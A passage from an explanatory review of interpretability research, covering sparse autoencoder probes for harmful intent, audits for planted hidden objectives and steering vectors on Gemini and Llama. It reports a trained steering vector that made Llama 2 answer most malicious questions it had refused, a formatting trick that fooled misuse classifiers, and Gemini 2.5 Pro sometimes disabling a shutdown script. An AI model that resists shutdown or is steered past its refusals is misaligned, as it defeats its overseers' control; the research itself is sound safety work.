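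An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents cannot add information. Any advantage of probing them had to come from making the right rule easier to learn. A dense probe has enough weights to combine many weak cues, some of which may be accidental features of the training data, such as differences in formatting. A probe limited to a few latents has to rely on those that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Gurnee and colleagues had argued for sparse probes on neurons partly because such probes have less capacity to memorise accidental correlations.

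Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that a good SAE would have a latent or a small cluster of latents for each. They expected the dense probe to do at least as well as the sparse probe on data like its training set, because it had learned from labelled examples and the SAE had not. But they expected the sparse probe to generalise better to unfamiliar data, because it would have picked up fewer spurious correlations.

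### The experiment

The team used Gemma 2 9B IT, a model with 9 billion parameters that was further trained to follow instructions in a chat. They read its activations at layer 20 of 42, where the probes were most reliable.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A prompt kept its "harmful" label even if a jailbreak got the model to comply, so the probes had to detect what the user wanted. For the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the team used a different collection of harmful requests, a set of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal set of chat data.

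A classifier learns only the distinctions it needs to separate its training examples. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe trained to separate politicians' names from random words may learn only to recognise people. To make the task harder, Google DeepMind altered many of the prompts. It added jailbreaks to some harmful requests, which made them look less harmful. In other prompts it kept the alarming text but added an instruction that gave the model an innocuous task instead. A probe that relied only on alarming words would misclassify both kinds of prompt.

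The training data contained four kinds of jailbreak and two kinds of innocuous instruction. The OOD set used two other kinds of each. When jailbreaks differed in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training data to make the OOD test harder. After these changes, the team had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 OOD examples.

A prompt contains many tokens, each with its own activations, so the team had to decide which ones the probe would see. Taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt worked best overall, but using the values at the marker that ends the user's turn was about as good. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, preliminary work by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, had covered the detection of biology-related misuse. According to Smith and colleagues, SAEs had a slight advantage there,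 and taking the maximum over the prompt helped considerably. Google DeepMind guessed that Gemma's activations at the end of the user's turn already combined the evidence of harmful intent, so searching the rest of the prompt added little.

### The results

| Probe | Training and validation data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, on all activations | AUROC of 1.0 on both | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| Single latent | Much worse, and unable to fit the training set | Below the dense probe, though sometimes close after fine-tuning |
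| Several latents | Nearly perfect with enough latents | Worse than the dense probe |

The dense probe did almost perfectly, even on jailbreaks and sources that were not in its training data. The sparse probes did well on data similar to their training data, but their performance dropped more when the data changed. The team had predicted the opposite for good SAEs.

It is unclear how many latents a sparse probe needed. In the post's summary, Smith and colleagues write that a probe could fit the training set with about 20, but in the results section they write that five or more largely closed the gap to the dense probe, although a small gap generally remained. They do not reconcile the two statements, and they give the sparse probes' scores only in charts. The difference matters because a person can inspect five latents much more easily than 20, and ease of inspection is a large part of an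 SAE's appeal.

Even a small gap in AUROC can matter near the top of the scale. A probe that scores 0.999 ranks one in a thousand pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order, while one that scores 0.99 misranks ten. But the baseline's score of 0.999 left almost no room for any other method to do better, so the test could hardly have shown a clear win for SAEs.

The team had worried that the comparison might be unfair, because Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, not on actual conversations. They might therefore have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat. After the disappointing first results, the team trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and also *fine-tuned* the existing ones, which meant briefly continuing their training on chat data. Both approaches helped about equally. Fine-tuning significantly improved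 the single-latent probes but closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

The team also tried resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, in case all of them already represented other concepts, and including the probes' own training prompts in the fine-tuning data. Neither change had a statistically significant effect. Smith and colleagues found this curious and suggested that their experiment might have been too noisy to detect real differences.

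To test whether the SAEs had lost useful information, the team also trained a dense probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activations $x$. This probe could use every number in the reconstruction, so a worse result could not be due to restricting the probe to a few latents. The table shows how much performance fell.

| SAE | Training data | Test data, same sources | OOD data |
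|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, the measure used for the main result, the original SAE lowered the OOD score from about 0.999 to about 0.95. The probe would then put about 49 pairs in a thousand in the wrong order instead of one. The score barely dropped on familiar data, plausibly because that data had enough overlapping cues for a probe to do without whatever the SAE had discarded. When the data changed, some of those cues may have stopped working, so the missing information mattered. Fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of the drop in the OOD score.

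### How good are linear probes?

Smith and colleagues were surprised that a linear probe did so well at a task that seemed so complex, and suggested that companies could use such probes to monitor their models cheaply. Later studies only partly support this suggestion. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), linear probes for harmful intent had an AUROC above 0.9 on both familiar and held-out data. But in *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, and their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources.

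The disagreement may come partly from the measures. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off, so a probe can still rank prompts well when its old cut-off no longer works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that cut-offs did not carry over from one dataset to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. Google DeepMind's OOD set contained prompts of that kind too, so the near-perfect score of 0.999 probably depends on the particular prompts and on how carefully the team prepared the training data. The score is therefore a poor guide to how a probe would perform in actual use, but this doesn't favour the SAEs, since they were given the same data.

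### Why the prediction failed

One explanation that Smith and colleagues considered is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. In that case, even a perfect SAE, with one latent for each concept the model uses, would give a poor sparse probe, while a dense probe could still add up many small contributions. The team thought this would be a fundamental problem for SAEs, because people want to detect things like harmful intent whether or not the model treats them as basic concepts. A milder version is that harmful intent is a vague category that depends on the labelers' values, but a dense probe should then have struggled when the data sources changed, and it did not.

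The SAEs may also have learned the relevant concepts poorly. Their latents may have captured the concepts only imprecisely, or the dictionary may have lacked some of the relevant directions, leaving the probe to approximate them with others. The experiment with reconstructions fits this explanation well because it shows that the SAEs lost relevant information, but it does not show how much of the sparse probes' shortfall that loss accounts for.

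Finally, spurious cues may have latents of their own. The case for sparse probes was that restricting a probe to a few latents would steer it towards the real signal. But if an SAE represents a coincidental pattern in the training data as neatly as it represents violence or danger, that restriction does not favour the real signal.

The team guessed that several of these problems contributed to the result. Better training might fix a blurred or incomplete dictionary, but it would not make harmful intent any simpler. Smith and colleagues said they could not draw a clear conclusion and were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They still regarded the result as a bad sign for the practical usefulness of SAEs.

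### The question-mark latent

The SAEs did help the researchers notice that question marks distinguished their harmless prompts, because one of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to them. They also found formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed these cues from the data before running the final comparison.

The discovery is good evidence that spurious cues can have latents of their own, since a k-sparse probe would quite likely have selected the question-mark latent. It also shows an advantage of SAEs, because the latents were interpretable enough for a person to spot the mistake, which would have been hard to see in a dense probe's thousands of weights. Because the flaw is in the data, researchers could use a small open model's SAEs to check a dataset before training a probe on the larger model they want to monitor.

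However, cleaning the data helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned the same accidental cues from the original prompts and done worse on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, but they did not measure the effect. They also thought they could have found the cues without an SAE, given more time, as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had done for other datasets with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

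### What the team decided

The team wrote in the post's summary that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Fundamental research here meant work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. The team would keep SAEs as "a tool in our toolkit" and expected them to be most useful for exploration, such as tracking down the cause of a model's puzzling behaviour. It said that it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs", and that it did not consider them useless or think that everyone should stop working on them.

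The team no longer believed that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to understand. It thought SAEs and related techniques were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon, and plausibly never would. Since the large investment in SAEs had made most sense as a bet on such a transformation, the team suggested that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. It explicitly presented this as a guess and did not estimate in the post how much investment would have been appropriate.

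Smith and colleagues gave other reasons for the change besides the experiment on harmful intent, including negative results from parallel work on probing, on steering models and on making them forget dangerous knowledge. Sam Marks disputed how much the test showed about SAEs, and copied into the comments an exchange in which Neel Nanda, the last author listed on the post, explained his reasoning further. Nanda said that several attempts at downstream tasks had failed, that SAEs had turned out to have many technical flaws, and that the few successes seemed niche or contrived, or were limited to discovering things. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses for them should not have been so hard to find.

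Members of the team disagreed about how much weight the probing experiment deserved. Nanda wrote that he would have been happy if the sparse probes had been slightly worse than the dense one. He took the size of the gap to mean that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent was not really one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were poor. His argument is stronger for the single-latent probes than for those with five or more latents, because the post describes the gap that remains with five or more as generally small.

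The team recommended that researchers still working on SAEs put much less effort into the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which its own gated and JumpReLU SAEs had been designed to improve. It suggested studying why SAEs fail on practical tasks, trying to fix known flaws such as feature absorption, and finding ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with less compute. The team itself planned to study how training changes a model's internals, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before they answer. It would consider returning to SAEs if it found an especially important and tractable problem, or if others made significant progress on the main flaws.

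## Was the decision on sparse autoencoders right?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought that Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent was poor evidence about SAEs in particular. Even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a sparse probe on its latents might still generalise little better than a dense one. In his view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He took the failure to show a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where he had seen no strong reason to expect interpretability to help.

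Google DeepMind's team had considered this possibility itself. For example, if harmful intent depends equally on 100 concepts, a probe limited to 20 latents can use only a fifth of the evidence, even if the SAE is perfect.

Marks was answering the team's earlier argument that SAEs should have done better on unfamiliar data if they worked as people had first hoped. The hope was that SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought of, represent each one crisply and, ideally, account for everything in the activations. In reply, Nanda stressed that several failures had changed his mind, and that the size of the gap was itself a bad sign. He thought that if linear probes can detect harmful intent and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the cause.

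Nanda is right about usefulness, since anyone who has labelled examples of harmful prompts should start with a linear probe. But Marks is right that a weak sparse probe can't show whether an SAE has learned the wrong concepts. His objection doesn't apply to one of the team's side experiments, in which a dense probe did noticeably worse on unfamiliar data when it used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This is direct evidence that these SAEs were incomplete. None of the experiments measured how well SAEs find things that nobody was looking for.

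The two sides largely agreed on that last use. A member of Google DeepMind's team wrote in the same thread that SAEs were still a "pretty neat unsupervised technique" for making partial sense of activations. The team member compared them to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels, and no longer expected them to find a model's true concepts. Marks said he had always treated them this way, but granted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation probably had to change their views substantially. Nanda thought most of the good applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses, though he wasn't sure this should be the field's central focus.

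They still disagreed about the value of discovery. Marks guessed that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He saw more value in correcting a model's reasoning when no available data isolates the fault. For example, it may be hard to collect data that distinguishes a model reporting what it believes from one reporting what it expects a person to believe. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if developers put as much effort into data as into interpretability.

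### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test of SAE probes and published it in 2025 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The paper isn't independent of Google DeepMind's decision, because Nanda was its senior author, Rajamanoharan was another author, and the team had cited it in March as one reason for the decision.

The researchers assembled 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had run on the front page. They compared five ordinary methods, from logistic regression (a standard way to fit a linear probe) to small neural networks, with SAE probes that used 16 or 128 latents. Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope's SAEs, and the core results held up on a Llama model.

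They asked whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had the ordinary methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on the test set, first without SAE probes among the candidates and then with them. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89. They would choose the SAE probe, and the recorded score would fall from 0.90 to 0.89. Choosing by validation score avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test set.

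With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected roughly this result, since a dense probe works well when there are many examples. They looked for an advantage in four harder conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
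| Class imbalance | Positives made up 5% to 95% of examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Covariate shift | Test prompts in another language or style, on 8 datasets | Worse than logistic regression overall |

One SAE latent seemed to represent mentions of living rooms, and it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was narrower than the concept in its description, and seeing this requires no assumption about how concepts combine. This failure therefore bears on Marks's objection more directly than the test on harmful intent does.

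Some of the paper's early results had favoured SAEs. At first every probe used only the last token of a prompt, and SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers instead took each latent's highest value across the prompt, the share rose to 19.6%. But this gave the SAE probes information from the whole prompt, while the baselines still used only the last token.

Taking the maximum of each raw activation is not a good remedy, because a single activation seldom means anything alone. If one token has activations (3, 0) and another has (0, 3), the result is (3, 3), which matches neither. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens matter:

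$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and $v$ is a direction like an ordinary probe's. A second learned direction, $q$, sets each token's weight, $a_t$. Adding this baseline to the comparison reduced the SAE probes' share of wins to 8.7%.

The same thing happened when the researchers used SAEs to find flaws in datasets. One latent helped them notice that texts by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop and texts by people in a space, but they could have found this with logistic regression. Another latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. That dataset's labels were wrong in 25% of cases, according to the majority vote of three language models. Logistic regression flagged such sentences too, but it had learned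 from the faulty labels and did considerably worse than the latent on the mislabelled examples. The paper's overall verdict gives little weight to this advantage of the latent.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight types of SAE introduced between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer types did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. This supports Google DeepMind's advice in March to put less effort into the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

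### Anthropic's classifiers for biology misuse

The main result on the other side came from Anthropic, where Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts related to biological weapons, using either an SAE's latents or the raw activations. They tested the classifiers on several artificial sets of prompts and one they called "human". When they took the highest value over the whole prompt, the latents did about as well as the raw activations on the artificial sets, or slightly better. On the human set, in an experiment with Claude 3 Sonnet, the raw activations did slightly better.

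The latents outperformed the raw activations most clearly on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into a computer encoding, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. This is the opposite of what happened with the living rooms. The training data may explain some of the difference, since 90% of it was biology text for this SAE, while Gemma Scope's SAEs had no such focus. If so, an SAE may be worth having for one important subject, provided the developer is willing to train it on that subject.

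Kantamneni and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that SAE probes have a general advantage. Anthropic had studied only one task, which might be one of the few where SAE probes win. Its baseline also took the maximum of each raw activation separately, a weak method that Kantamneni and colleagues had replaced with a stronger one. Neither group ran the stronger baseline on Anthropic's prompts, so the dispute is still open. Bricken and colleagues had presented their work as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline.

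They also found that a classifier given only the reconstruction error, the part of the input that the SAE leaves out, did about as well as one given the latents. The researchers suspected that this was due to shrinkage, which leaves a little of every active latent in the error.

As at Google DeepMind, the latents were useful for finding mistakes in the data. One latent, which responded to instructions about academic formatting, pushed the classifier towards "harmless". The researchers added three wordings of such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. An attack they devised by studying the raw activations was far less effective. So the SAE exposed a weakness in both classifiers, although it didn't prevent it.

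### Partly random dictionaries

Researchers with no ties to the three developers have since tested whether the usual scores for SAEs are meaningful. Because the true directions in a real model's activations are unknown, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, and checked how many of the true directions each one found.

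| Frequency of the true features | TopK SAEs | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 99.9% recovered | Almost none recovered |
| Some far more common than others | 43% recovered | 7% to 9% recovered |

The second row is closer to real language models. All four types captured around 71% of the variation in those activations, so the reconstruction score did not reflect that one had found several times as many true features as the others. Almost all the features they found were among the most frequent, which is a bad sign for using them to detect rare, dangerous thoughts. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, but the percentages don't carry over to Gemma because the artificial features were independent of one another, and real concepts are not.

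In the second part of the study, Korznikov and colleagues trained normal SAEs on real activations, along with constrained versions in which some components kept their random starting values or had to stay close to them.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation captured by the reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a language model can explain the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
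| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These near-ties are weaker evidence against SAEs than they look. The handicapped SAE with a reconstruction score of 0.79 was only partly random. Each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, so a direction of length 1 could still have a learned component of length 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the researchers froze the directions completely, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, so training clearly achieves something. On sparse probing, however, completely frozen directions matched a trained SAE at one setting, with both scoring 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance.

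These findings partly support Google DeepMind's decision and partly undermine the evidence for it. They weaken the argument that SAEs must have found real concepts because people can explain their latents. They also weaken the case for sparse probing as a measure of dictionary quality, which was part of Marks's complaint. Korznikov and colleagues described their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

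### Discovery and audits

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the evidence by distinguishing two kinds of task. In the first, a developer looks for a known concept, such as harmful intent. In the second, the goal is to discover unknown concepts, as when a hospital wants to learn what in its records predicts a patient's health. The paper argues that the negative results all come from the first kind of task, and that SAEs are especially powerful for the second. A linear probe can't easily compete at discovery because it has to be trained on labelled examples of a concept someone has already identified.

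Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, reaches much the same conclusion. One of its examples is a project on why models invent facts. While exploring with SAEs, the researchers came across latents that seemed to track whether the model knew anything about the person or thing it was asked about. By changing those latents, they could make the model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The researchers had not been looking for anything related to refusing to answer, so they are unlikely to have merely found a direction that disrupts answers.

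The evidence on hidden goals is more mixed. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective and challenged other researchers to discover it. SAEs helped, but Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which looks for text with a related meaning, was also a good method. Google DeepMind pointed out that the investigators had been given a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, which they might not have in a real investigation.

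Newer work has tried to make such searches more systematic. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted three objectives in language models, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and advocating Ptolemy's epicycles. On a Mistral model, the first relevant latent ranked 12th with an SAE trained for the audit and 9th with a crosscoder, a related method that learns one dictionary for two models. An auditor could reach either latent in minutes. But repeated recommendations of a fictional dessert are also easy to notice by talking to the model, and the comparison covers only methods from the SAE family.

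Latents usually need a lot of filtering before they are useful to an auditor. In *AuditBench* (2026), an automated auditor can request the most active latents from 50 fixed prompts. A second language model first removes those about low-level syntax and discards positions in the text where the active latents don't form a coherent group.

According to Google DeepMind, a small Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey also used SAE latents, along with probes, steering and other techniques, to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 before release. Their use in real audits is better evidence that SAEs are useful than a success on a planted objective, although it doesn't show that the audits needed them. On one important problem with Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did no better than a simple steering vector. Personal information may be an exception to the negative results on known concepts. Google DeepMind cites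 work in which SAEs made better classifiers for it, but worse ones when all the data was in English.

On 22 December 2025, three weeks after publishing its new approach, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its SAE collection. The release is compatible with the company's position in March, when it cut back research on improving SAEs but kept them as a tool. It shows that the company expected outside researchers to find such tools useful, but that is weaker evidence of their usefulness than a task on which they help.

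On balance, the team was right to stop trying to perfect SAEs and to keep using them for exploration. The results on known concepts have held up across many datasets, and SAEs have succeeded mostly in discovery, where the team expected them to. The team's guess that the field had over-invested is harder to assess. The answer depends on how much an unexpected discovery is worth and what the same researchers would otherwise have done, and no experiment has measured either.

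### The December 2025 change of goal

In the December post, Google DeepMind went further than it had in March and said it had made "significant tactical errors" in its work on SAEs. It thought it would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had measured success by performance on proxy tasks rather than by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The team had taken up SAEs because they might make any activation interpretable, but it had learned little about whether they would in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that helped make SAEs popular.

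Nobody could judge an SAE's usefulness from its reconstruction error. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and the team didn't know how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. A *proxy task* is a clearer test of usefulness. The team starts with a goal it can't yet test, such as detecting hidden aims in powerful future systems, and picks a task it can test now, such as having researchers look for a goal that colleagues have planted in a current model. The task is a good proxy if success at it would make the team more confident of reaching the larger goal.

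Proxy tasks can also mislead. The post gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. It could score very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely. The team's own test on harmful intent had a different problem: the baseline's score was nearly perfect, so SAEs had almost no room to do better. Marks had complained about this kind of choice in March. He welcomed the focus on practical tasks but thought researchers had often picked ones where interpretability had no realistic chance of an advantage.

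The team also gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, disappointed by the progress that it and others had made. The error in SAEs showed no sign of going away, and larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. When researchers disable one component of a network, others compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. The most important behaviour now occurs in large models that reason at length and use tools over many steps, and most existing techniques struggle there.

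The team's new rule is to try the simplest method first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a task. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations. The team also tries to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before it looks for a proxy task to check the results. In its own list of objections, it answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether it was just giving up, and accepted that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering.

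### The case for continuing

A few days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his personal opinion. He compared testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. Fully understanding the model would be like using a proper debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also argued that future systems will probably be very different from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

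Gao disagreed that ambitious work lacks feedback, because researchers can replace a model's activations with those predicted from an explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, which he took as a sign that plenty of progress was left to measure. To show that progress was possible, he cited a 2022 study that needed over two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, to explain one simple behaviour. His team could now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new method, because his team had trained its own models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers had studied an existing one. Gao acknowledged this, and that the approach can't itself scale to the most capable models.

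One commenter doubted that the goal was coherent. They argued that an AI system learns so much detail about the world that no person could hold a full explanation of it in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the aim is only a fairly reliable answer, the commenter saw little difference between it and the pragmatic approach. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that when developers select models using a signal from their activations, they favour models whose faults don't show up in that signal. A deeper understanding might hold up better under this selection because it would let developers fix the cause of the faults.

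Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, criticised the pragmatic approach in defence of basic science. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, he argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Rohin Shah, who helped write the safety team's research summaries, replied that many people think smaller, incremental steps can substantially reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world happens that way. The post concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and says the team disagrees about how much of it to do. But it argues that too many researchers already choose such work because they enjoy it.

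The two camps agree more about what the field should do than about what will succeed. Google DeepMind wants reverse-engineering to continue as one of several bets, and the commenter who doubted Gao's goal wanted most of the projects he listed to go ahead.

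## Steering vectors on Gemini and Claude

*Steering* alters a model's activations while it runs, in the hope of changing its behaviour without retraining it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both tested steering on their own commercial models. The Google DeepMind researchers called their result "largely negative" and ended the project, while Anthropic called its results "mixed". Anthropic later found a better use for steering when it audited a model that often recognised its safety tests as tests.

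### How steering works

The usual procedure adds the same list of numbers to the activations of every token at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the token's activations, $v$ is the *steering vector*, and $\alpha$, the steering factor, sets how far to push the activations along $v$ and in which direction. In the invented SAE with three latents, fermentation had the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding five times that direction to the activations (1, 0) gives (4, 4), which raises the reading for fermentation from 0.6 to 5.6. But fermentation's direction overlaps with those of cooking and chemistry, so their readings rise too, from 1 to 4 and from 0 to 4. Steering towards one concept can therefore push a model towards related ones. If the factor is very large, the added vector overwhelms the original activations and the model writes gibberish.

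The simplest way to choose $v$ is to take the difference in activations between two contrasting texts, as in Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe. To reduce noise, researchers often average this difference over hundreds of pairs. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the desired behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Researchers can also use the direction $d_i$ of an SAE latent as $v$, which doesn't require collecting examples of the behaviour.

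Researchers can also train the vector directly. Cao, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), because averaged vectors often failed. In one example, they asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, whether to report a buried hoard of gold or secretly keep it. They appended the letter of the greedy answer and used an averaged vector to steer the model towards wealth-seeking, but it still recommended honesty. The activations at the answer letter apparently did not represent the behaviour it stood for.

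Their method, which Google DeepMind calls BiDPO (short for bidirectional direct preference optimisation), uses pairs of full answers to a question $q$: a target answer $r_T$ and an opposite answer $r_O$. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only $v$, to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \log(1 + e^{-z}), \qquad z = d\beta\left[\log\frac{P_{dv}(r_T \mid q)}{P(r_T \mid q)} - \log\frac{P_{dv}(r_O \mid q)}{P(r_O \mid q)}\right].$$

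$P$ is the probability that the original model gives an answer, $P_{dv}$ is the probability after adding $dv$ to the activations, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. Suppose the vector raises the probability of a right answer from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers that of a wrong one from 0.4 to 0.1. With $d = 1$, $z$ is 0.21, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59. Training picks $d$ at random from 1 and −1. When $d$ is −1, it subtracts the vector and rewards the opposite change, which trains the same vector to work in both directions.

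The trained vector got a small version of Llama 2 to answer 73% of a set of malicious questions that it had previously refused. An averaged vector had no effect on its refusals.

### BiDPO on Gemini 1.5

Google DeepMind's North American alignment team wanted to draw out everything a model knows, so that people could rely more on its answers and use its feedback to train other models. The team hoped steering would improve performance more than prompting or fine-tuning, need only a few dozen examples, and be quick enough to counter new jailbreaks. Averaged steering vectors had done well on Gemini 1.0 models, but early evidence suggested they would not work on Gemini 1.5, so the team turned to BiDPO.

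The vectors were trained on 256 questions from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with one correct answer per question. The two main baselines were putting the same 256 questions and their answers into the prompt, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights in every layer.

On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, BiDPO raised accuracy by 16 points, compared with 4 for the long prompt and 17.8 for LoRA. So the vector did not beat fine-tuning even then, but it came close with far fewer parameters. For a model with 50 layers, a LoRA of a common size has about 12,800 times as many. Other early results were also promising:

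- One training step on a single question raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 10.5 points and cost at most one point on three other tests.
- When Flash answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, a larger Gemini model preferred the steered answers 56.6% of the time.
- An internal client strongly preferred steered models to models that received instructions in a system prompt.

The vectors lowered the model's scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, when it reasoned step by step. The team concluded that a real product would need *conditional* steering, which applies the vector only in certain situations.

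Google then upgraded the model, and nearly all of these advantages disappeared.

| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, first version | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, second version |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | About 75% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| BiDPO vector | About 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | About 92% | At least 95% |
| LoRA and BiDPO together | 93.3% | No gain from combining them |

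The vector added 17.6 points on the second version, slightly more than on the first, but the baseline had improved much more. The first version learned little from examples in its prompt, so prompting left much of its ability on TruthfulQA unused, and the vector brought out some of that ability. The second version followed instructions and learned from examples much better, so a prompt was enough. In hindsight, the team thought it might have saved a lot of time by noticing how poorly the first version learned from examples.

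The gap of 2.4 points between BiDPO and prompting is too small to show that the vector was worse, because with a few hundred questions each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. But the team wanted a method that beat the standard ones, and the other results were also unfavorable. The vectors now slightly worsened the model's free-form answers, which the researchers confirmed by rating pairs of answers without knowing which was which. Vectors the team selected for doing little harm elsewhere transferred to other tests somewhat less well than a prompt with 32 examples. Training on a single question no longer produced a significant gain, while LoRA gained 13 points from just 16 questions, which weakened the case that steering needs unusually little data.

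With a new vector for the second version, the internal client also changed its mind and strongly preferred the model with the system prompt. This result is hard to interpret because Google DeepMind did not say what the client was using the models for, but it was the project's only comparison involving an actual user.

### A false gain and the checks that would have caught it

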